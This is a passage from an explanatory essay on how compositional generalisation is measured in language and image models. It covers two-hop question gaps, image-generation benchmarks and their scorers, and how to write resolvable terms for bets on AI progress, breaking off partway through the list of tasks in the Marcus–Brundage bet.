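| 5 to 7 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The model gets both facts right for seven questions but fails to combine them for three of those, so the gap is 3/7, or 43%. Its plain accuracy on the combined questions is 50%. Question 8 does not count towards the gap. The model may have guessed the answer, or it may have been trained on text containing both the book's title and the author's birth year without learning how they are connected.

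Now suppose a larger model recalls both facts for all ten questions and combines them correctly for six. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but the gap is still 40%. Nearly all of the improvement came from recalling more facts.

Press and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the GPT-3 family, where making the models larger did not close the gap. Results for newer models are more mixed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. One task was to find the capital of the country that contains a given park.

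| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% to 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% to 18% |

Scale shrank the gap, but with diminishing returns. The gap did not shrink at all between Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version and its instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. Allowing a model to reason before answering was associated with a larger drop in the gap than a nearly sixfold increase in size. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret the o4-mini result cautiously because OpenAI has not disclosed how the model differs from GPT-4o. Their short prompts also differ from Press's full questions, so the two sets of results can't be treated as one trend.

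Writing down the intermediate answer splits a two-hop question into two easy ones. The ability to answer without this step develops late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these. Everything the model needed was in seven short sentences. Guessing gives 33.3%, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers (the standard design) reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. These models are small by current standards, so the result is better evidence of how slowly the ability emerges than of whether today's largest models have it.

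Models seem to fail at the second step. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at working out the intermediate answer internally but hardly any better at using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes cases in which a model finds the right intermediate answer but its later layers don't use it.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model computed the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internals of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and saw the English antonym appear before the model translated it into Spanish, but they could not detect the director when the model went from a film to its director's birth year. Both routes produced correct answers, and accuracy was only weakly related to which one the model used.

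The gap may be overstated. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model can answer a single-fact question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. If a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, it will recall both only 81% of the time, so it will show a gap of about 19% even if it combines them perfectly. The paper therefore tests recall of the facts in two ways and counts a wrong answer as a failure of composition only if the model passes both tests.

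### Longer chains of steps

Two hops are few enough that a model might use shortcuts. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used problems that can be made arbitrarily long: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. They drew each problem as a graph of intermediate results. The graph's depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, and its width indicates roughly how many results the model must track at once.

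GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right without any examples in the prompt, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on every intermediate step did not fix this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

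Wrong answers were often partly right. For example, a model can get the last digit of 347 × 589 from 7 × 9 = 63 without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned shortcuts of this kind, and argued that the models solved whole problems mostly by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training.

They also argue that mistakes accumulate over the steps, just as errors on single tokens do in a long answer. A model that is 99% reliable per step gets a 100-step problem right only 37% of the time, but one that is 99.9% reliable gets it right 90% of the time. Accumulating mistakes therefore make long problems harder but don't set a fixed limit. A model that checks its work can also recover from some of its mistakes.

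More recent work avoids the problem by never showing the model a long task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They used a harness, software that runs a model and controls what it sees. Their preferred harness keeps a long document outside the model's view and lets the model write code that sends short pieces to fresh copies of itself, so each copy gets a small problem of a familiar kind.

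This harness uses the same idea as least-to-most prompting, except that the model learns to split the tasks itself. After training only on short tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model in the harness handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model often scored higher on the short training tasks but did much worse on the long ones. Whether AI can do a task may therefore depend on whether the model is used alone or with software around it.

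### Scaling under controlled conditions

None of this directly tests whether scale alone produces compositional generalisation, because nobody controls the training data of large models. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built an artificial setting where they could control it. They defined *M* modules, each a set of numbers specifying part of a small calculation. A task combines up to *K* modules, so the number of possible tasks grows roughly as *M* to the power *K*. They trained ordinary neural networks, with no components designed for composition, on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

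Networks trained on more tasks did better on unseen combinations, and so did larger networks when they had enough data. With 16 modules and three components per task, the best networks' outputs on unseen tasks were nearly perfect (*R*² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match). The format of the instructions, whether a list of modules, words or examples, made little difference. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so the networks were not just memorising a fixed share of the possible tasks.

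Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to *M*, while memorising every task takes exponentially more. This could explain why larger networks learned the general solution, but the proof shows only that the solution exists, not that training will find it.

The result depends on what the training data cover:

- Every module has to appear somewhere in training.
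- The modules must not fall into separate groups that never appear together.
- No module can be too rare. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rare ones clearly lowered accuracy.

The last condition fits the SCAN results, where the network could use "jump" only after seeing it in a fair number of combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also found that the variety of combinations matters for vision models, not just the amount of data.

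This is the best direct evidence that scaling can produce compositional generalisation, and it counts against the strong claim that neural networks need built-in symbolic parts to achieve it. It is weaker evidence about any particular language model, because nobody knows whether web text meets these conditions for the combinations in a given bet. More scale also doesn't always help. *COGITAO* (2025) found no significant improvement on visual puzzles between 1 million and 25 million parameters, but this is compatible with the earlier result because the range of sizes was small and the amount of training data stayed fixed.

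### Making sure that a combination is new

Lake and Baroni knew that their networks had never seen "jump twice" because they had chosen every training example. Nobody can be that sure about a model trained on much of the web. If it handles an unusual combination correctly, it may have composed the answer or it may have read something very similar. CFQ's divergence formula doesn't help, because it needs the proportions in the training set. Hupkes and colleagues used an artificial language because they similarly worried that models trained on natural text might perform well through memorisation or rules of thumb.

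Testers have three main ways to make it more likely that test items are new to the model, and the simplest is to invent words. In a small English-to-French experiment, Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy", which contains a made-up word, to the training data 1,000 times. They then asked the network to translate eight other sentences using the word, such as "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". It got one right, compared with all eight for the real word "tired". If the model is already trained, the tester can define the new word in the prompt. The word should be newly invented, since "dax" and "daxy" have been in published papers for years.

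Generated test items are usually new to a model because there are so many possible ones. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers to multiply, so a random pair is almost certainly not in any training set. But a new item can still follow a familiar pattern, and a model that has seen thousands of SCAN commands may find a new one easy. A generator can also record which rules went into each item, as CFQ's does, so that researchers can see which combinations a model gets wrong.

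A private set of questions, written after the model's training ended and never published, protects against copied answers. But outsiders can't inspect them, and the questions are no longer entirely private once the tester has sent them to a developer's servers. Keeping questions private also doesn't make the combinations in them unusual, since a private question can still be about something as common as a brown cat.

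These methods work best together, and with a comparison between combinations the model has been shown and new ones. Suppose a tester invents 20 verbs and 20 modifiers, which give 400 combinations. The tester defines the words in a prompt, shows some of the combinations and asks for 200 others. The model might score 98% on single words, 96% on combinations shown in the prompt and 71% on new ones. The 25-point drop would be reasonable evidence of a problem with new combinations, since sampling error on the last score is only about 3 points. If the model had also scored 71% on the combinations it had been shown, the more likely cause would be the output format or answer length, as with COGS.

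Scoring a model's outputs doesn't show how the model produced them. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes asking a model to produce the rules behind a task and measuring how compositional those rules are. That could help researchers understand the model, but someone would have to judge the rules to resolve a bet. For a bettor who only wants to know whether the model can do the task, new items with one correct answer each are probably better.

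## Testing compositional generalisation in image models

Tests of image models also use new combinations of familiar parts, which here are objects, colours, positions and numbers. Researchers mostly test five skills.

| Skill | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | A red bench and a green apple | A green bench and a red apple |
| Spatial relations | A cat to the left of a dog | The cat is on the right |
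| Counting | Four sheep | Five sheep |
| Negation | A table with no cups on it | A table with a cup on it |
| Parts and wholes | A compass with its needle pointing at the setting sun | The needle points somewhere else |

Matching tests check whether a model can tell which caption fits a picture, while generation tests check whether it can draw a picture that fits a prompt. The 2022 bet was about generation, which is harder to score because a person or program has to judge each picture.

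### Matching captions to images

Each item in Winoground, which Tristan Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model can't pass by ignoring word order, because it couldn't tell the captions apart, or by ignoring the images, because each caption is right for only one of them. However, some items also require common sense or knowledge of the world, so a model that handles composition correctly can still fail them.

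Another 2022 test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), pairs a single image with its true caption and altered versions of that caption. Some true captions can be guessed without seeing the image, as when the choice is between "a man riding a bicycle" and "a bicycle riding a man". SugarCrepe, a later test, uses more natural wrong captions to prevent this. But Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* that SugarCrepe's true captions are still more likely in ordinary text. A simple check for any matching test is to run a language model on the captions alone. If it picks the true caption more often than chance, part of the score has nothing to do with vision.

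Pearson and colleagues, from the universities of Bristol and Amsterdam, avoided the problem by using computer-generated pictures of plain shapes in eight colours. No caption was more plausible than another, and they could decide which combinations a model saw during fine-tuning. For example, a model might see red spheres and grey cubes but no red cubes. They compared three models:

- CLIP scores how well a text fits an image, after encoding each separately.
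- ViLT processes the words and the image together.
- The Diffusion Classifier uses the image generator Stable Diffusion in reverse, choosing the caption that best helps it remove noise from the picture.

Each model chose from five labels, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Two of the wrong labels matched the correct one except that the colours, shapes or positions were swapped.

| Model after fine-tuning | Colour and shape, familiar pairs | Colour and shape, new pairs | Left and right, new arrangements |
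|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.4% | 23.4% | 34.8% |
| ViLT | 99.9% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 51.9% | 73.0% | 38.3% |

ViLT could bind colours to new shapes fairly well, but none of the models could reliably tell left from right. Scores depended heavily on which wrong options were offered. CLIP got 94.1% on the new left-right arrangements when it chose only among unfamiliar labels, without the near misses, because it could usually pick the right label just by recognising which shapes were present.

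The study is well controlled, but the models are old and small. CLIP's 34.8% had a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs. The "new" pairs were left out of the fine-tuning data, but all three models had already learned from large collections of images, which probably included some red cubes.

### Checking generated pictures with a detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) became a standard test of image generation. Its 553 short prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting (two to four of something), one coloured object, relative position, and two objects in different colours. Most of the scoring relies on an object detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises.

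For "a photo of a red bench and a green apple", the detector looks for a bench and an apple. The program then crops the picture to each object, paints over the background in grey, and has CLIP choose the most likely colour. To check positions, it compares the centres of the objects' bounding boxes. The picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

The best open models of 2023 scored 15% on position and 35% on two-colour binding. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) later tested six open models on GenEval, including two sizes of Infinity.

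| Model | Position | Two-colour binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2023 result in each column | 15% | 35% | 61% |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 27% | 59% | 68% |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 58% | 77% | 82% |

The larger Infinity model was much better at exactly the skills that critics had considered hard. But this compares only two sizes, and the larger model came out later, so its training may have differed in other ways. By March 2026, *RAISE* (2026), a method that checks and refines images before choosing one, had reached 94% overall, which leaves little room for improvement.

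Shahabadi and colleagues also used T2I-CompBench++, which extends T2I-CompBench and has eight categories: colour, texture and shape binding, flat and three-dimensional spatial relations, other relations such as "holding", counting, and complex prompts. The gains from model size varied more between categories on this benchmark. The score for flat spatial relations rose from 0.24 to 0.37, but the score for three-dimensional ones rose only from 0.406 to 0.414.

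These scores depend on the scorer and are not percentages of correct pictures. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai et al., 2026) used a GPT-4 model to score images on the original T2I-CompBench from 1 to 100, and reported scores of up to 90 for three-dimensional relations. A forecast that names the test but not the scorer could resolve true or false depending on which scorer is used.

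### Adding concepts one at a time

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) varies difficulty by changing the number of concepts in each prompt. A program picks one object at random and adds between one and seven more concepts, such as a colour, a number, a texture, a style or another object. GPT-4o turns the list into a natural prompt, rejecting impossible combinations (a triangle-shaped person) but keeping strange ones (a glass horse). GPT-4o then answers one yes-or-no question about the picture for each concept. The picture scores 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise.

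Random sampling can produce millions of prompts, most of them new to any model. In 2024, many models scored below 25% on prompts with three added concepts and below 10% on prompts with four. Wu and colleagues traced part of the weakness to LAION, a widely used collection of captioned images in which very few captions combine more than three such concepts. This fits Redhardt and colleagues' finding that composition depends on what the training data cover.

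### One prompt, step by step

SANEval combines a detector with a vision-language model, a language model that can also take in images. Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, describe how it scores a picture for the prompt "a yellow peach and a lime ceiling":

1. A language model lists the objects and their attributes: a peach (yellow) and a ceiling (lime).
2. It adds synonyms and broader terms for each object, and the detector searches the picture for all of them. In this picture it finds the peach but no ceiling.
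3. The program crops the picture to the peach and asks a vision-language model, "What color is the Peach?" The question leaves out the expected answer so as not to give it away.
4. The model answers "Yellow", which matches the prompt, so the peach scores 1. The ceiling scores 0 because the detector didn't find it.
5. The picture's score is the average, 0.5, with a note that the ceiling is missing.

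The same picture would score 0 under the all-or-nothing rule of GenEval or ConceptMix. SANEval also gives half marks for the wrong number of objects, and at least half marks for a close colour, such as turquoise instead of blue.

Step 2 is the least reliable step. Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes by hand and found that 96.6% were right, but they did not count the objects the detector missed. Missed objects could matter a lot, since removing the synonyms cut scores by between 43% and 76%.

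The highest average score among six image generators was 0.50 on about 5,000 simple prompts and 0.40 on 250 harder, human-written ones. With a single object in the prompt, the average colour score was only 0.62, so either the models often got the colour of one object wrong, which would be surprising given their GenEval scores, or the scorer was too strict. With more than ten objects, colour scores fell to 0.41 and shape scores from 0.37 to 0.13.

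### Why longer prompts fail more often

Scores like these often fall partly because errors accumulate over the elements of a prompt, as they do over the tokens of a long answer, so the decline alone doesn't show that models can't combine many things at once. A model that gets each element right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get every element right in 59% of five-element prompts and 48% of seven-element prompts.

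Comparisons with humans need the same care. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, found that DALL-E 3 and five vision-language models performed well below human participants, particularly on scenes with more than five objects and several relations. The gap can widen on complex scenes even if a model has no special difficulty with them. If a person gets each element right 99% of the time and a model 90%, they are 9 points apart on one element, but the person gets all of eight elements right 92% of the time and the model 43%.

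A model that really lacked attribute binding would show a different pattern. If it drew every object and every colour in the prompt but assigned the colours at random, it would get a picture of *n* objects in *n* different colours entirely right once in *n*! attempts, on average.

| Coloured objects | Each pair right 90% of the time | Colours assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% |
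| 4 | 66% | 4% |

Four objects are enough to separate these two explanations with a few dozen pictures.

A similar check works on published scores. Jaiswal and colleagues ran Qwen-Image, an open image model, on ConceptMix. They generated 16 pictures for each prompt, used a Gemini model to choose the best one, and scored only that picture. The last column of the table below gives the success rate per element that would produce each score if errors were independent.

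| Added concepts | Elements, with the first object | All right | Implied rate per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 92.8% | 96% |
| 3 | 4 | 74.3% | 93% |
| 5 | 6 | 60.1% | 92% |
| 7 | 8 | 49.6% | 92% |

The score fell by 43 points, but the implied rate per element fell by less than 5 points. If that rate had stayed at 96%, the score with seven added concepts would have been about 74%, so having more elements to get right explains a bit less than half of the fall. Some of the rest probably comes from the mix of concepts, because objects are the easiest thing to draw and longer prompts contain a smaller share of them. ConceptMix starts every prompt with an object, and under its sampling rule objects make up about 63% of the elements in the shortest prompts but only 34% in the longest.

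Jaiswal and colleagues got higher scores by having a vision-language model criticise each picture and an image editor fix the mistakes. With the same number of generating and editing steps, this raised Qwen-Image's score with seven added concepts to 66.5%, which implies about 95% per element. As with the harnesses for language models, this makes it less clear whether "the model" can do the task.

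### Detectors, vision-language models and people

An object detector is good at finding and counting ordinary objects, but the one GenEval uses recognises only 80 kinds. It can also mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap too much. A vision-language model can answer questions about anything, but it is less reliable on relations than on objects. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), another image-generation test, Gemini's judgements differed from the human consensus in 168 of 1,200 cases, and 53% of those cases were about composition or relations.

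In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, judge 117 difficult details in pictures. It did much better when it first drew boxes and guide lines on the picture, for example extending a compass needle to see whether it meets the sun.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GenEval's detector and colour check, on 2023 models | 83% |
| GPT-4o on ConceptMix, objects | 91% |
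| GPT-4o on ConceptMix, spatial relations | 73% |
| Gemini on *UniGenBench++* | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on *GenOlympiad*'s difficult details, unaided | 68% |
| The same, with boxes and guide lines | 92% |

People don't agree perfectly either. Pairs of GenEval's raters agreed 88% of the time, so its detector was nearly as good as another person.

High agreement on average can hide weakness on difficult cases. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon et al., 2024) found that question-answering methods did not clearly beat CLIPScore, a simple measure of text-image similarity, on a hard set of real mistakes by image models. SANEval's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with human ratings of 500 pictures, which dropped to 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues stopped rounding the average human rating. GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ had correlations of about zero on the same pictures, even though the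 four human raters largely agreed with one another. I would not use any of these three scorers to settle a bet over a single picture.

Human raters miss details in long prompts. In about 9% of cases, Wu and colleagues' raters gave an overall verdict that contradicted their answers about the separate concepts. When prompts had seven added concepts, the raters also graded much more generously than GPT-4o, probably because they overlooked mistakes. Asking about one element at a time helps human raters as well as automated ones.

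### Scores that drift as models improve

An automatic scorer that is accurate when a test comes out can become inaccurate later. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of GenEval pictures from eight models released over three years.

| Model | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
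| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (large) | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The scorer was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognise correct pictures from newer models that looked different. The scorer also ranked the models in the wrong order, with Qwen-Image well ahead of Gemini. A forecast that Gemini would reach 90% on GenEval would have resolved as false under the official scorer, even though human judgement put Gemini above that threshold.

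*EPIC* (2026), a later paper that proposes another method for composing images, also reports results suggesting that GenEval marks correct images as wrong. Of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 190 (84%) to be correct. This is one model's judgement, but the disagreements covered every category.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't remove the problem. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of Qwen's vision-language model as judges, asking each a single question about the whole prompt. Each agreed well with people on image models older than itself and less well on newer ones. Asking a separate question about each element of the prompt reduced this drift.

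Their replacement test, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". In the best result, human judges marked 85.3% of elements correct but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If errors on each element were independent, about 38% of whole prompts would be correct, so most of the gap between the two scores is not evidence of a failure to combine elements.

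Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. Many of the wrong attributes belonged to another object in the prompt. The models therefore still made binding errors in late 2025, though they did far better than chance.

### The hardest tests of 2026

The best recent scores vary enormously with the prompts and the marking. Google's Nano Banana Pro (also called Gemini 3 Pro Image) was the top image model on both of these 2026 tests:

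| Test | Prompts | Marking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Image Description Prompts* | 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs | Partial credit | 84.8 out of 100 |
| *GenOlympiad* | 801 prompts chosen to defeat current models | Partial credit | 40.0 out of 100 |
| *GenOlympiad* | The same | All or nothing | 23.9% |

The first result comes from *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026). Its scoring can be generous with partial credit. A rival model, FLUX.2, got 50 out of 100 for a "car-shaped mailbox" that was not car-shaped, because the picture had the right colour, wheels, snow and lettering. The judge was also a Gemini model, so it may have been biased towards Google's pictures, although it was not told which system had made each one.

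*GenOlympiad* has the opposite bias, since its prompts are difficult by design. Many also require more than composition. For one prompt, the model has to find 23 dice values that add up to 131 before it can draw the dice.

Hu, Bell and Zheng had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the image model's all-or-nothing score from 14.9% to 33.0%. Its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts with a hidden calculation, but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial and 3D reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5%, higher than any image model, by writing a program that draws the picture, though its pictures were less attractive than those of the best image models. The low total on *GenOlympiad* is therefore weak evidence that image models can't combine familiar parts. The spatial score is more relevant, and even GPT-6 Astra got only 26.7% on that.

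## Writing terms that can be resolved

Google's Nano Banana Pro did very well on one 2026 test of image generation and badly on another. A forecast that AI will draw complicated scenes correctly by 2028 could therefore come out true or false depending on who checks it and how, so people who want to bet on it have to agree on terms first. Precise terms are easy to apply but may measure something the two sides never disagreed about. Looser terms can stay closer to the disagreement, but someone has to interpret them.

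### The system, access and the date

If a forecast names one model or company, both sides know exactly what to test. But companies can withdraw models or merge with other companies. Manifold's *what will happen in 2026 related to*, a group of questions on a prediction-market site, included one on whether xAI would go public. After xAI merged with SpaceX, a trader had to ask whether SpaceX's listing would count (it would).

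Terms that allow any AI system avoid this problem and are closer to what most people mean by "AI can do it". They also help the optimist, the person betting on success, because only one system has to pass. The optimist is usually the best person to pick that system, since a sceptic could pick a weak one and a neutral judge has little reason to search hard. But the optimist should pick before anyone draws the test items. Otherwise they could try the items on twenty models and submit the one that happened to pass.

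The two sides also need to agree on whether software around the model counts as part of the system, because it can change the result. On SCAN's length split, breaking up each command first raised accuracy from very low to nearly perfect.

If the terms require a public system, either side can run the test, and sceptics can look for failures that the developer missed. For a forecast about whether AI can spot a certain rule violation in videos of chess games, Ren and Khoja's *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (2025) requires that testers or the public have had ample opportunity to find games that the system gets wrong. Allowing unreleased systems gives a better idea of what AI can do and stops a delayed release from deciding the bet, but outsiders then have to trust the developer. Ren and Khoja accept a private system for a forecast about film scripts, provided that its existence is confirmed,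 but only public tools for one about mathematics research.

The deadline can apply to having the ability or to demonstrating it. If AI only has to *have* the ability by then, testing can continue afterwards, and an ability that nobody had noticed still counts. But the two sides may then argue about whether a model tested in March could have done the task by a December deadline. If someone has to *demonstrate* the ability by the deadline, the bet can end that day, but the side that predicted the ability may lose only because nobody tried to demonstrate it.

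### The items, the attempts and the pass mark

Fixed test items let both sides see exactly what they are agreeing to and let anyone rerun the test later. However, developers can train on published items, on purpose or by accident. New items avoid this problem, but the two sides must agree on how to draw them.

Manifold's market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs* resolves positively if Marcus, or another sceptic in the same role, can find three extremely obvious questions that a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. An average teenager must be able to answer them, and bizarre tricks don't count. A sceptic could try thousands of questions to find three, so a chatbot that was right 99.9% of the time might still fail this test. Drawing questions at random from a generator like ConceptMix's would instead show how often the chatbot fails, which is usually more useful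 for a forecast about ordinary use.

The number of attempts can matter more than any other term. Suppose that the optimist wins if an image model succeeds on at least three prompts out of five, the rule in the 2022 image bet. If each image is right with probability *p* and the model gets *n* tries per prompt, the chance *q* of at least one correct image for a prompt, and the optimist's chance of winning, are:

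$$q = 1-(1-p)^n \qquad\qquad P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

With a 20% success rate per image and a single try, *q* is 0.2. The chances of exactly three, four and five successes are 5.1%, 0.6% and 0.03%, so the optimist wins about 6% of the time. With ten tries, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so *q* rises to 0.893 and the optimist wins about 99% of the time.

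| Success rate per image | Optimist wins with one try per prompt | Optimist wins with best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 77% |
| 20% | 6% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |

A model needs a 50% success rate per image to have an even chance of winning with one try, but only 6.7% with ten. Extra tries also give the judge more chances to accept a bad picture. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad pictures, a model that never draws a correct picture still wins 32% of the time with ten tries.

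These figures assume the tries are independent, which real ones may not be. If a model can always draw a fifth of such prompts and can never draw the rest, extra tries at the same prompt don't help, and the optimist's chance stays at 6%. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

A single try measures reliability, which matters if nobody will check the output. Allowing several tries tests whether the model can do the task at all. Many people use image generators this way, making a few pictures and keeping the best. But if a person picks the best output, the result depends partly on that person's skill.

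A pass mark based on few items is easy to apply, but the result depends heavily on chance. A model that answers 40% of prompts correctly would get at least three out of five right 32% of the time, but at least 30 out of 50 only 0.3% of the time.

Terms can also require several conditions to hold at once, which makes them easy to fail. *zeshen's shortform* discusses a 2026 wager in which the person betting against economic upheaval wins only if every condition on a list holds in February 2029. One condition is that no occupational category in US statistics has lost half its jobs. zeshen agreed with that bettor on everything else but pointed out that some categories are so small that one could easily lose half. Five independent conditions that are each 95% likely will all hold only 77% of the time.

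### The cost limit, the judge and the fallback

Without a cost limit, the forecast covers what AI can do at any price, and a rich developer can succeed by paying for thousands of attempts. A limit keeps the forecast closer to practical use but can make the outcome depend on prices. The limit must also be consistent with the rule on attempts. If an image costs four cents, a limit of 40 cents per prompt allows at most ten attempts.

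Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* records a bet between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper.

An official score needs no judge, but the scorer may be wrong, as GenEval's increasingly was. A named expert can assess things that no automatic test can, such as whether a proof is interesting. Taylor also lists a $1,000 bet between two other people on whether Litt will say, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced interesting mathematics. That bet will be quick to settle, but it depends entirely on Litt's opinion. Ren and Khoja name Litt as the judge of a forecast very like the one in Besiroglu's bet. There is no reason to expect an unfair verdict, but both sides should ask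 whether a judge has money on a similar question. A panel reduces the effect of one person's bias but takes more work to arrange.

Bettors can also let a forecasting site decide the outcome. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that someone will invent artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, and uses a Metaculus question to settle the bet. The two sides don't have to write their own definition of AGI, but the site could close, reword the question or resolve it late.

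If the judge becomes unavailable or nobody can run the test, the two sides can cancel the bet or use a substitute. Cancelling is simpler, but it gives the side that expects to lose a reason to cause delays. A substitute preserves the bet but involves more discretion. Ajeya Cotra made several forecasts for 2026 that allowed AI systems large computing budgets, and planned to rely on knowledgeable friends' judgement if a direct test was impractical. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored all ten forecasts in August with a lot of help from two AI models.

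A fallback clause can be ambiguous too. Someone who wanted to bet against Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, proposed cancelling the bet if major laboratories deliberately slowed AGI development. When OpenAI revealed that it had spent months testing GPT-4 before its release, readers disagreed about whether that counted as a slowdown.

### Stakes and odds

Someone who risks *R* dollars to win *W* breaks even, on average, if their probability of winning is:

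$$p^* = \frac{R}{R+W}$$

The break-even probability is 50% at equal stakes and 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, in the Burja offer. Taking a bet suggests that the bettor's probability is above break-even, but not how far above. The bet is weaker evidence if the bettor has motives besides money.

Large stakes encourage both sides to read the terms carefully, but they exclude people with less money and give the loser more reason to dispute the result. In long bets, money also loses value while the two sides wait. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders on world growth by 2043. The two agreed to pay the later market value of index-fund shares instead of fixed sums.

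Winning money afterwards is of little use to someone who expects rapid AI progress to end in catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying first. Under the terms in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the person who expects the world to survive pays the other immediately and gets the money back with extra if it does.

The table gives one possible set of terms for a forecast that image models will attach colours and clothing to the right characters by the end of 2028.

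| Choice | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | The optimist picks one AI model, with its usual software, a week before the test |
| Access | Anyone can pay to use it |
| Date | The developer released it by 31 December 2028 |
| Items | A program draws 100 new prompts after the optimist has picked the model |
| Attempts | Only the first picture for each prompt counts |
| Pass mark | At least 80 prompts entirely right |
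| Cost limit | $1 per prompt |
| Judge | Both sides name three people now, and the majority decides |
| Fallback | Both sides name substitute judges now. If nobody can run the test by 31 March 2029, the bet is off |
| Stakes | $500 each, in cash |

Under these terms, a model that gets 85% of such prompts right would pass about 93% of the time, and one that gets 75% right would pass about 15% of the time.

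### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a much broader bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers and answer questions about its characters.
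2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert.
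7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
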